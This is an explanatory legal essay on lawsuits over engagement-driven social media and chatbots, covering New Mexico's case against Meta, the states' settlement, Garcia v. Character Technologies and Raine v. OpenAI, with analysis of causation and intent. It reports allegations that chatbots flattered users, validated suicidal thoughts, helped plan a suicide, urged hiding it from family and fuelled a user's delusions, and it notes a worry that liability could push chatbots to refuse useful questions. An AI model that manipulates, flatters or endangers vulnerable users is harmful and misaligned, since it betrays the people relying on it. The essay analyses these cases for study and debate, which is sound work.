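Torrez used two legal theories. A deception claim concerns what a company told people about its product. A public nuisance claim concerns an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Polluting a stream is a public nuisance if it kills fish that anyone may catch, but not necessarily if it only spoils the water for fifty landowners along the stream. The table shows how each theory worked in the case, based mostly on the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court.

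| Claim | State of mind | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The jury found willful violations | Minors used the apps because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks | Penalty of up to $5,000 per violation |
| Nuisance under the state's statute | Meta acted "knowingly" | Meta contributed substantially to harm across the community | Order to end the nuisance |
| Nuisance under common law (judge-made law) | No knowledge required | Same as above | Order to end the nuisance, and damages in some cases |

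The jury decided the deception claim. To count the violations, it had to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the apps because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. It estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

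This is a but-for test of the decision to use the app, not of any illness. A teenager who joined because of a misleading assurance and came to no harm would still count. The finding on intent is also narrow. Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* describes the violations as willful, but a company can willfully hide a risk while hoping nobody gets hurt.

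Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second trial in May, and ruled for the state on August 6 under both the statute and the common law. "Knowingly" in the statute could mean that Meta knew it was designing for engagement, or that it knew the design was harming teenagers. Biedscheid's findings support both readings. A 2018 internal report called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like", and a 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviors associated with problematic use.

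Statistical knowledge is less of a problem in the states' cases than in an individual's lawsuit. The injured party is the public, so a company that knows its product will harm many teenagers knows about the harm in question, even if it can't name any of them.

### How the state proved cause

The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state. Ward combined a 2023 survey of New Mexico students with published medical research to estimate what epidemiologists call an attributable fraction:

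attributable fraction = (actual cases − cases expected without social media) / actual cases

Ward put this at 26% for symptoms of depression and 20% for symptoms of anxiety. One in 10 children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those in the age group with a mental health concern. The two figures imply that nearly half of the age group had a concern, so the definition must have been broad.

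Suppose 1,000 teenagers have symptoms of depression and Ward's 26% is right. Social media is then a but-for cause of 260 of these cases, but nobody can tell which. If each teenager sued with no other evidence, all 1,000 would lose, because a 26% chance of being one of the 260 falls short of the civil standard of proof. The state can present the 260 cases as a single harm to the public without identifying them.

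Ward adjusted the estimate for other influences recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on it. The causal claim therefore relies on published research, and Meta's experts testified that this research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and schools.

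Ward also compared social media with no social media. That comparison doesn't show how many of the 260 would have stayed well with a feed that ranked posts by something other than engagement. It is therefore stronger evidence that the product caused harm than that optimizing for engagement did.

Ward's percentages also did not separate Meta from its competitors. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than use Instagram. Biedscheid relied on school staff who named Instagram as their largest source of trouble, and on an expert who considered Meta's platforms a substantial contributing factor. He also followed a California case that applied the substantial factor test to makers of lead paint, so the harm done by rival platforms did not excuse Meta. Meta pointed to other causes of poor mental health in New Mexico, such as abuse and poverty. Biedscheid responded with a rule from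 injury law that holds a defendant responsible for the full harm it causes, even if the victim was already fragile. He applied that rule to the state's teenagers as a group.

Some of the harm involved sexual predators who did intend it, but they found some of their targets through a recommendation system that was doing what Meta had optimized it to do. The system suggests accounts that a user is likely to engage with, and for predators those included children's accounts. An internal Meta document from June 2019 reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens."

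### What the New Mexico judge ordered

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to limit what the court could do. It argued that a judge may order a factory to stop its emissions and clean up, but may not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are the pollution, which spreads to schools, hospitals and the police.

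The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* likens the payment to the cost of an environmental cleanup, since New Mexico's nuisance statute generally does not allow damages. The state had proposed a 15-year program, but the judge thought this would mean treating harms that did not yet exist, so the fund will run for five years.

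The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The Jerusalem Post reports that he also limited notifications and tightened controls on adults' contact with minors. Meta said it would appeal.

PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the judge refused Torrez's request to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms. Yet his ruling attributes the nuisance to the platforms' objective, stating that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. It also quotes testimony from Arvind Narayanan that Meta could optimize for other things, such as safety, educational goals or what users say they value over the long run.

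The factory comparison may help explain the gap. If posts are the product, choosing which ones to show looks like production, which a court should leave alone. But a factory can often filter its smoke without changing what it makes. In a feed, the same ranking delivers the product and some of the harm, so there may be no way to filter out that harm without changing the product.

### The Oakland trial and settlement

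Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. In August 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, began hearing the claims of four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey). According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research to show that the company understood the risks.

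Meta settled on August 26, in the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that only $12 billion of the larger sum is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar rules and payments.

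Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day by entering a consent judgment, which makes the agreed terms enforceable in court (MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the judgment contains no finding that the company intended or caused any harm.

### Does the settlement change the objective?

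The terms for teenagers show which parts of the product the parties agreed to change.

| Term | What it changes | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent allows more | Amount of use | None |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, and fewer notifications during school | Time of use | None |
| No like counts by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Features around the posts | None |
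| Controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm | Which posts the feed may show | None, though the system has fewer posts to choose from |
| Option of a chronological feed that is not personalized | How the feed orders posts | Removes it, but only for teenagers who switch or whose parents require it |

The settlement therefore mostly caps exposure to the ranking system. A teenager who keeps the default feed will still see posts ranked for engagement. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that design which holds young people's attention is "the business model working as intended." On that view, engagement is a good proxy for revenue, and teenagers bear the harm.

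The two-hour cap reduces optimization pressure on the heaviest users. If a girl would otherwise spend three hours a day on Instagram, better ranking can no longer keep her there beyond two. But a boy who spends 40 minutes a day could still spend another 80, so Meta still gains by making his feed harder to leave. In the video app example, a midnight block might have let the fifteen-year-old sleep, but her two hours would still have been full of distressing videos.

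These terms address the harm mainly by limiting how much teenagers use the apps, and when, but that doesn't prove that either side thought usage was the cause. The states had blamed the apps' design, and Meta denied all the claims. Time limits were probably easier to agree on because they let Meta keep the ranking that helps it sell advertising, and because an auditor can check a two-hour limit far more easily than a change to the ranking system's objective. An order about ranking would also have led to a dispute over Section 230 and the First Amendment.

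### Reactions to the settlement

Torrez told Gioino (2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*) that the deal was real progress but weaker than what New Mexico had won in court. It has no direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, and it has weaker safeguards against adults who send children private messages. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, objected that the deal leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. The Center for Democracy and Technology was more worried about the age checks, which will apply to all users and could threaten their privacy and free expression.

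Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, wants someone independent to measure the harm that young people experience. The settlement's auditor will assess how Meta carries out the changes and how well they work, but the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. Independent oversight matters more under a cap than it would under a new objective, because Meta's ranking system will keep learning from engagement and will get no information about teenagers' health.

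Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute is less troubled by the gaps. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), he points out that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted, and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal offers Google and TikTok an "off-ramp" from similar suits by the states, if they accept the design changes and the price.

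Meta presents the agreement as a new industry standard that builds on its earlier work for parents and teenagers. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the rules can succeed only if other platforms follow, because teenagers move between dozens of apps. Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals face the same limits, but the argument has some merit, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

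### Why the school districts lost in California

New Mexico used disruption in schools as evidence of harm to the public, but school districts that sued over the same kind of disruption in California's state courts have failed. In November 2026, a state appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims against Meta and other platforms by four districts in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the appeals court agreed with the trial court.

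The districts had argued that the companies addicted their students and so interfered with the running of their schools (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2024). Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who later presided over K.G.M.'s trial, dismissed the claims in June 2024, reasoning that the districts do not experience the addiction themselves and that it does not physically injure them (Insurance Journal, 2024). Her grounds ranged from Section 230 to the economic loss doctrine, under which someone who has lost only money generally can't sue for negligence (Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, 2024). The usual justification for the doctrine is that almost any injury costs other people money, so without a limit a careless company could owe damages to a victim's school, employer and insurer as well as to the victim.

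This limit applies even if the companies caused the districts' costs. A school might prove that it would not have needed to hire two more counselors without Instagram, and still have no claim. A state avoids the limit when it asks a court to end a public nuisance, because it is acting for everyone affected and not seeking repayment of its own losses.

Federal courts have been more willing to hear the districts' claims. In November 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) rejected the argument that such claims go beyond the limits of nuisance law in all nineteen states at issue. It called public nuisance a flexible way to deal with new means of causing harm. But it dismissed the claims under the laws of Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina, whose highest courts had been reluctant to expand the tort (Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public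 Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024)). In February 2026 the same court cleared a Kentucky district's case for trial (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026)), and the companies later settled it for $27 million. More than 1,000 other districts have filed similar claims, and Meta's settlement with the states leaves them free to continue.

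## Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI deaths and delusions

Plaintiffs suing social media companies mainly blame the way those companies deliver other people's posts. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the families suing over ChatGPT and Character.AI can point to harmful words that no other user wrote. This makes it easy to blame the AI itself. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a despairing teenager reads like a conversation in which one of two people is at fault.

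But the families are suing companies, so a court has to ask which people designed the system, what they wanted it to increase, and what they knew. The term "AI-caused" may accurately describe where the words came from, but it doesn't identify any of those things. Chat logs help show how the product affected the user. The jurors in Kaley's trial had to infer what years of scrolling had done to her, while a chat log records exactly what the product wrote and how the user replied, though not what else was happening in the user's life.

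### What the Garcia ruling decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to fictional characters, and he talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within months and withdrew from the people around him. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his problems. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

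Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that the allegations could support those claims if proven.

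The companies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' messages. AEI, a think tank, notes that the companies could cite many earlier cases in which courts had dismissed suits over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment may protect an algorithm that carries out a person's choice about what to publish, but perhaps not an AI tool that makes the choice itself.

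On this reasoning, a company that says no one who works there chose the chatbot's words weakens its claim to free speech but strengthens its claim that it intended no harm. Goldman rejects Conway's approach in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the court could have asked who the speaker was.

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because strict product liability applies only to products and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. She ruled that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway made a but-for argument that the harmful conversations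 were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a feed. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video shows, but a chatbot expresses warmth only through its words. An age check is clearly design and a single sentence is clearly content, but a trained tendency to agree with users is both, because it affects every conversation and a company can't remove it without changing what the chatbot writes. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, as he did in the social media cases. His objection is strong for the tendency to agree, the trait that matters most in the ChatGPT cases, but weak for age checks.

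The claim that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing required actual knowledge, not just recklessness. Character.AI's founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model at Google. According to Garcia, Google refused to release that model in 2021, and its employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a system's text. Judge Conway found it plausible that Google therefore knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman replies that Google may have thought later changes had fixed the problem, a possibility the judge could not consider at that stage.

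Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Goldman, Conway found that the conduct was neither outrageous enough nor directed at Garcia herself, so the dismissal did not depend on what the company intended.

The rest of the case never reached a jury. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google settled it and four other cases in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

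### The chain of causes in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The family's amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan, and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. The table sets out the alleged causal chain.

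| Link | What the Raines allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety because it was competing with Google and others | Partly admitted. OpenAI tracks how often people return, but says it does not measure success by time spent. |
| Design | OpenAI used memory, human-like warmth and agreement to make users dependent | Partly admitted. OpenAI has said that a later version was too agreeable and that memory sometimes made this worse. The purpose is only alleged. |
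| Dependence | Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April | Alleged. The logs could confirm the numbers, but not the reason for the increase. |
| Harm | ChatGPT's encouragement led to his death | Alleged. OpenAI denies it. |

The Raines have yet to prove any of these links in court. OpenAI's admissions about excessive agreement concern the update it released on April 24 and 25, about two weeks after Adam died, so his parents still need evidence about the version he used. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can make a small model encourage vulnerable users, which makes this link plausible in general, but they don't show that it happened in GPT-4o.

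OpenAI's instructions to its models may be the strongest evidence for the link between goal and design. The Raines say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told it to give users who raised the subject "a space" to feel heard, and not to change or leave the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

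The lawyers say these changes were meant to increase engagement, since a refusal ends a conversation. But someone who wanted to help suicidal users could have made the same changes, because a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. The May 2024 instructions also told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The text of a rule can't show why a company wrote it, but internal messages might, particularly if staff compared the versions by how long users kept talking.

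The increase in Adam's use is similarly weak evidence. It followed the February change, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more even without that change. OpenAI could check whether other distressed teenagers also used ChatGPT more after the change. An increase among many of them would be evidence of general causation, but not of what caused Adam's death.

Even if the Raines prove the whole chain, they will not have shown that OpenAI wanted a user to die. A company intends dependence, like the compulsive use in Kaley's case, only if it plans for it as a way to increase engagement. Several of the Raines' claims are based on strict liability and negligence, which require neither kind of intent.

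### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* describes the company's court filing. According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had asked people around him for help but they had ignored him. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

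Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. Like the abuse in Kaley's records, though, they do not rule out that the product made things worse. They may also count against OpenAI, because he told ChatGPT about them, and a chatbot arguably needs to respond more carefully after such a warning.

The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI had tried to protect users like Adam. But if he was exchanging more than 300 messages a day by April, 100 referrals over several months is a low rate, and the family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him between referrals. The referrals also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of risk. They don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam, and there is no settled rule on whether a company counts as knowing what only its software has detected.

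According to the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service. Edelson objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The terms-of-service argument is close to the misuse defence in product liability law. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that someone used its product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, but it usually has to design for foreseeable misuse.

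If OpenAI wrote instructions for conversations about suicide, it would have difficulty showing that it could not have foreseen a distressed teenager confiding in ChatGPT. Its position would be stronger against a user who deliberately disguised a question's purpose to get around a safeguard, but a court would still have to ask how easily the disguise worked and whether OpenAI knew this. Blaming a child for breaking the terms of use also risks making that child what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

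### Does suicide break the chain of causes?

An intervening cause is a later act, by the victim or someone else, that may cut off an earlier actor's liability. Courts long treated suicide as an intervening cause, holding that it was a free and deliberate choice and the legal cause of the death. The rule also protects people such as a harsh employer or a former partner, who might otherwise be sued whenever someone they had treated badly took their own life.

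One exception covers those who have custody of a person, such as hospitals and jails. The Florida cases that Conway cited base a hospital's duty on the patient's confinement and on the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain them. Garcia conceded that no company had custody of her son. A chatbot company can monitor conversations, and after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced alerts to parents when their teenagers seem to be in distress. But such a company cannot restrain its users, so the exception fits chatbots poorly.

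Courts have also made an exception when the defendant's wrongdoing put the victim in a mental state in which they could not control their actions. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier years matters most to this exception, because the family would have to show that ChatGPT caused such a state. Some courts, including California's, are more willing to hold a defendant liable for a suicide if the defendant meant to cause the victim serious distress. A goal of increasing engagement would rarely show that intent, since a company can want users to depend on its product without wanting them to suffer.

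The families' best argument is probably the more general principle that a later act does not normally cut off liability if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a company that sells a lock any key can open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Similarly, if a chatbot's design is defective because it encourages suicidal users, a user's suicide is the danger a careful designer should have guarded against.

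Conway reasoned in a similar way when she held that the companies had a duty of care. She wrote that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and that they could control that risk. But duty and cause are separate questions, and she did not rule on whether Sewell's act had broken the causal chain.

Encouragement makes the traditional rule harder to apply, because the rule assumes that the defendant acted first and the victim then made an independent choice. The Raines allege that ChatGPT took part in Adam's deliberations for months. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on the facts about causation, and cites a California case that applied the substantial factor test to a death.

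### When a user harms someone else

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to GPT-4o. Both estates are suing OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Adams's estate also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her.

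The two estates' claims rest on the same conversations but involve different intervening acts: Soelberg's suicide in his estate's claim, and his attack on his mother in hers. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as cutting off liability too, unless it was foreseeable. But Soelberg allegedly believed that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him, so his attack may have been less of an independent choice than most crimes. The plaintiffs would still have to show how much of that belief came from ChatGPT rather than from Soelberg himself.

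The defences based on the user's conduct are weaker against the mother's estate. Adams took no part in the conversations, so nobody can accuse her of misusing the product or breaking its terms.

The two estates may also need different evidence of what OpenAI knew. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already in state court. Seeborg refused on April 13, reasoning that a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. For example, OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania is some evidence that it knew about delusions, but much weaker evidence that it expected deluded users to attack their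 relatives.

OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

That defence is harder to use once someone has named the dangerous user, because the company then knows about a particular user and a particular potential victim, not just a statistical risk. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but the alleged victim's lawyer said it had refused to act for months.

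### The cases pending in December 2026

Most of the private suits are now together in San Francisco. On February 3, 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, including those of the Raines and Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the request, but both of those plaintiffs opposed it. Murphy paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the coordinated proceeding.

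At least three of these plaintiffs are living users suing over harm to themselves. If they claim that ChatGPT caused or deepened their delusions, there is no suicide to break the chain of causation, and the dispute is mainly about whether the chatbot made them ill.

State governments have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependence. Because a deception claim concerns what the company told the public, it can avoid much of the argument over intervening causes,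 as New Mexico's claim against Meta did.

On the same day as the eight state suits, four more people filed private suits in San Francisco. One suit is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the cases to join JCCP 5431. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

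The rulings in *Garcia* and the Soelberg case leave several questions undecided:

- **Speech:** Conway declined to say whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the settlement ended the case before she had to.
- **Product:** She treated parts of an app as a product, but did not say on which side of her line a trained tendency to agree with users falls.
- **Intervening cause:** Neither judge decided whether a user's suicide or crime cuts off a company's liability when its chatbot encouraged the act.
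- **Engagement:** Neither judge decided whether an engagement goal caused anyone's death.

It is also unclear whose state of mind counts when the chatbot wrote the words. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that four of the suits base negligence claims on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, using a doctrine that treats breaking certain laws as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI's staff probably never saw most of these conversations, so to prove deliberate encouragement, the plaintiffs will have to rely on what people at the company decided about the design, or persuade a court to attribute the chatbot's words to the company as if an employee had written them.

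## Three legal proposals for locating intent behind an AI system

When a chatbot writes harmful words or a feed selects harmful videos, usually nobody at the company chose those words or videos. Legal scholars disagree about where courts should look for intent in these cases. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think AI systems have no intentions, so courts should ask whether the people behind them acted reasonably. Martin Hilbert thinks every system carries the intentions of many people, which courts can trace and grade. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional and attribute it to a person or company. To compare these proposals, we first need to distinguish aiming at a result from foreseeing it.

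### Aiming at a harm and foreseeing it

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. She describes a man who pumps water into a house after someone else has poisoned it. If he pumps in order to kill the people inside, he poisons them intentionally. But if he knows about the poison and keeps pumping only because it is his job, then by her criteria he supplies the water intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally, because the poisoning plays no part in his reasons.

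The team behind the video app resembles this second man once an analyst has proved that the feed is making users ill. It intentionally keeps a feed that increases time spent, but it does not aim at the illness. If the team instead learned that sleepless users watch more and changed the app to keep them awake, the sleeplessness would be a means to more viewing, and the team would intend it even if it regretted it.

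The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, gives this distinction moral weight. It holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that would be wrong to cause as an end or a means. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctrine also requires the good result to be important enough to justify the harm. A company that shows that a child's illness was only a side effect has met just part of the test, and some extra viewing time would hardly justify making the child ill.

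Ordinary speech doesn't follow the distinction closely. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In one, the chairman hears that a new program will increase profits and harm the environment, and he replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. In the other, the program will help the environment, and he gives the same reply. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

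The chairman's aim and knowledge were the same in both versions, so whether the side effect was good or bad seems to have changed the answers. Knobe concluded that moral judgments influence whether people see an action as intentional. Some critics think people used "intentionally" only to express blame. On either explanation, if the public calls an engagement harm intentional, that is weak evidence that the company aimed at it. If a company's feed happened to cure users' loneliness, people would probably not say the company had done so intentionally.

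### Substantial certainty and very large numbers

American tort law counts some foreseen harms as intended. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. In *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, Simons (2006) explains how the third Restatement of Torts defines intent. A person intends a consequence if their purpose is to produce it, or if they know it is substantially certain to result. The drafters put the two meanings in separate subsections so that courts could choose just one. Some courts had already done so. In 1994, for example, an Ohio appeals court held that knowledge alone was not enough for a claim of battery by second-hand smoke.

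The definition causes trouble when a product has very many users. Suppose that a change to a feed gives each of 50 million users an added risk of serious illness of 1 in 100,000:

expected number of people harmed = 50,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 500

If the risks are independent, the actual number will nearly always be between about 430 and 570, and the chance that nobody falls ill is effectively zero. Each user still has a 99.999% chance of escaping the added harm. The company can therefore be almost certain of roughly how many people will fall ill, but it has almost no way to tell which users they will be.

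A literal reading of the definition might count these 500 as intentional injuries. A comment in the 2005 draft of the Restatement rules this out by treating knowledge as intent only if the defendant is practically sure of injuring a specific person or a member of "a small class of potential victims within a localized area." Simons supports this limit, arguing that a manufacturer should not be liable for battery or any other tort merely because it knows that some users will inevitably suffer serious harm.

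One reason for the limit is that almost any large and useful business can predict injuries. A company that sells ladders knows that some customers will fall. If courts called those falls intentional, they would skip the question of whether the ladders were reasonably safe. Whether a harm counted as intentional would also depend on the size of the business. A rival with 1,000 users and an identical feed would have about a 1% chance of harming anyone, so it would not be nearly certain of causing harm, as the larger company was, even though both had behaved the same way.

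The limit is harder to defend when a company can identify the people most at risk. Suppose its software flags 100 users in crisis, each with a 5% chance of serious harm if the feed stays unchanged. The chance that at least one of them is seriously harmed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. These users are a small class of potential victims, but they may live all over the world, and the phrase "localized area" fits factory fumes better than an app. Simons calls the comment's solution imperfect but a good start, and a court could reasonably extend it to a list of flagged users.

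Even when statistical knowledge does not amount to intent, it is good evidence of negligence if the company could have avoided the 500 illnesses cheaply. Simons also cites a comment in the Restatement on product liability that uses such knowledge to argue for strict liability. Because manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control, their knowledge that some flawed units will reach customers "entails an element of deliberation about the amount of injury". The comment concerns errors in making individual units, but a company that estimates 500 illnesses and ships the change anyway has deliberated in much the same way.

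### Ayres and Balkin: judge people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) begin *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* by describing a loophole in the many legal rules that require proof of a state of mind. If a company replaces an employee with a program, there may be no state of mind to prove, and the company could escape liability.

Their main example is defamation. A public figure in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes for a politician, it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. A court would ask whether its makers chose the training data carefully, tested the system, added filters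 and kept it up to date.

They generalize this into two strategies. First, courts can hold the people who design, maintain and use a program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the rule for a human actor would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If a human would owe more than reasonable care, as a financial adviser does to a client, a company that uses AI for the same job should owe that higher duty too. Second, where a rule still requires intention, courts can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

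The case for dropping the state-of-mind requirement is that it exists to protect liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. Courts protect honest but mistaken speakers because fear of lawsuits might otherwise silence them, and a program can't be frightened into silence. But a company afraid of liability may build a chatbot that refuses to answer useful questions. Ayres and Balkin answer that free speech protection is generally the same whether courts base it on speakers' rights or listeners' rights, and that listeners' rights do not protect someone who defames with actual malice. That reply is incomplete, because the actual malice rule also protects careless speakers, partly for the public's benefit, and their proposal would take that protection away from careless designers. The problem is smaller for engagement harms, since victims can already sue for negligence.

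The presumption of intent is more doubtful. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule about consequences that a person knows are certain or substantially certain, but a foreseeable consequence may be quite unlikely. If courts applied the presumption to every foreseeable harm, negligence and intent would become nearly the same. In a shorter version of the proposal, Ayres and Balkin tie the presumption to what the actor knows. That helps when the actor is a person, but it is unclear what knowledge of its users' health can be attributed to a feed.

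### Hilbert: trace and grade the human intentions

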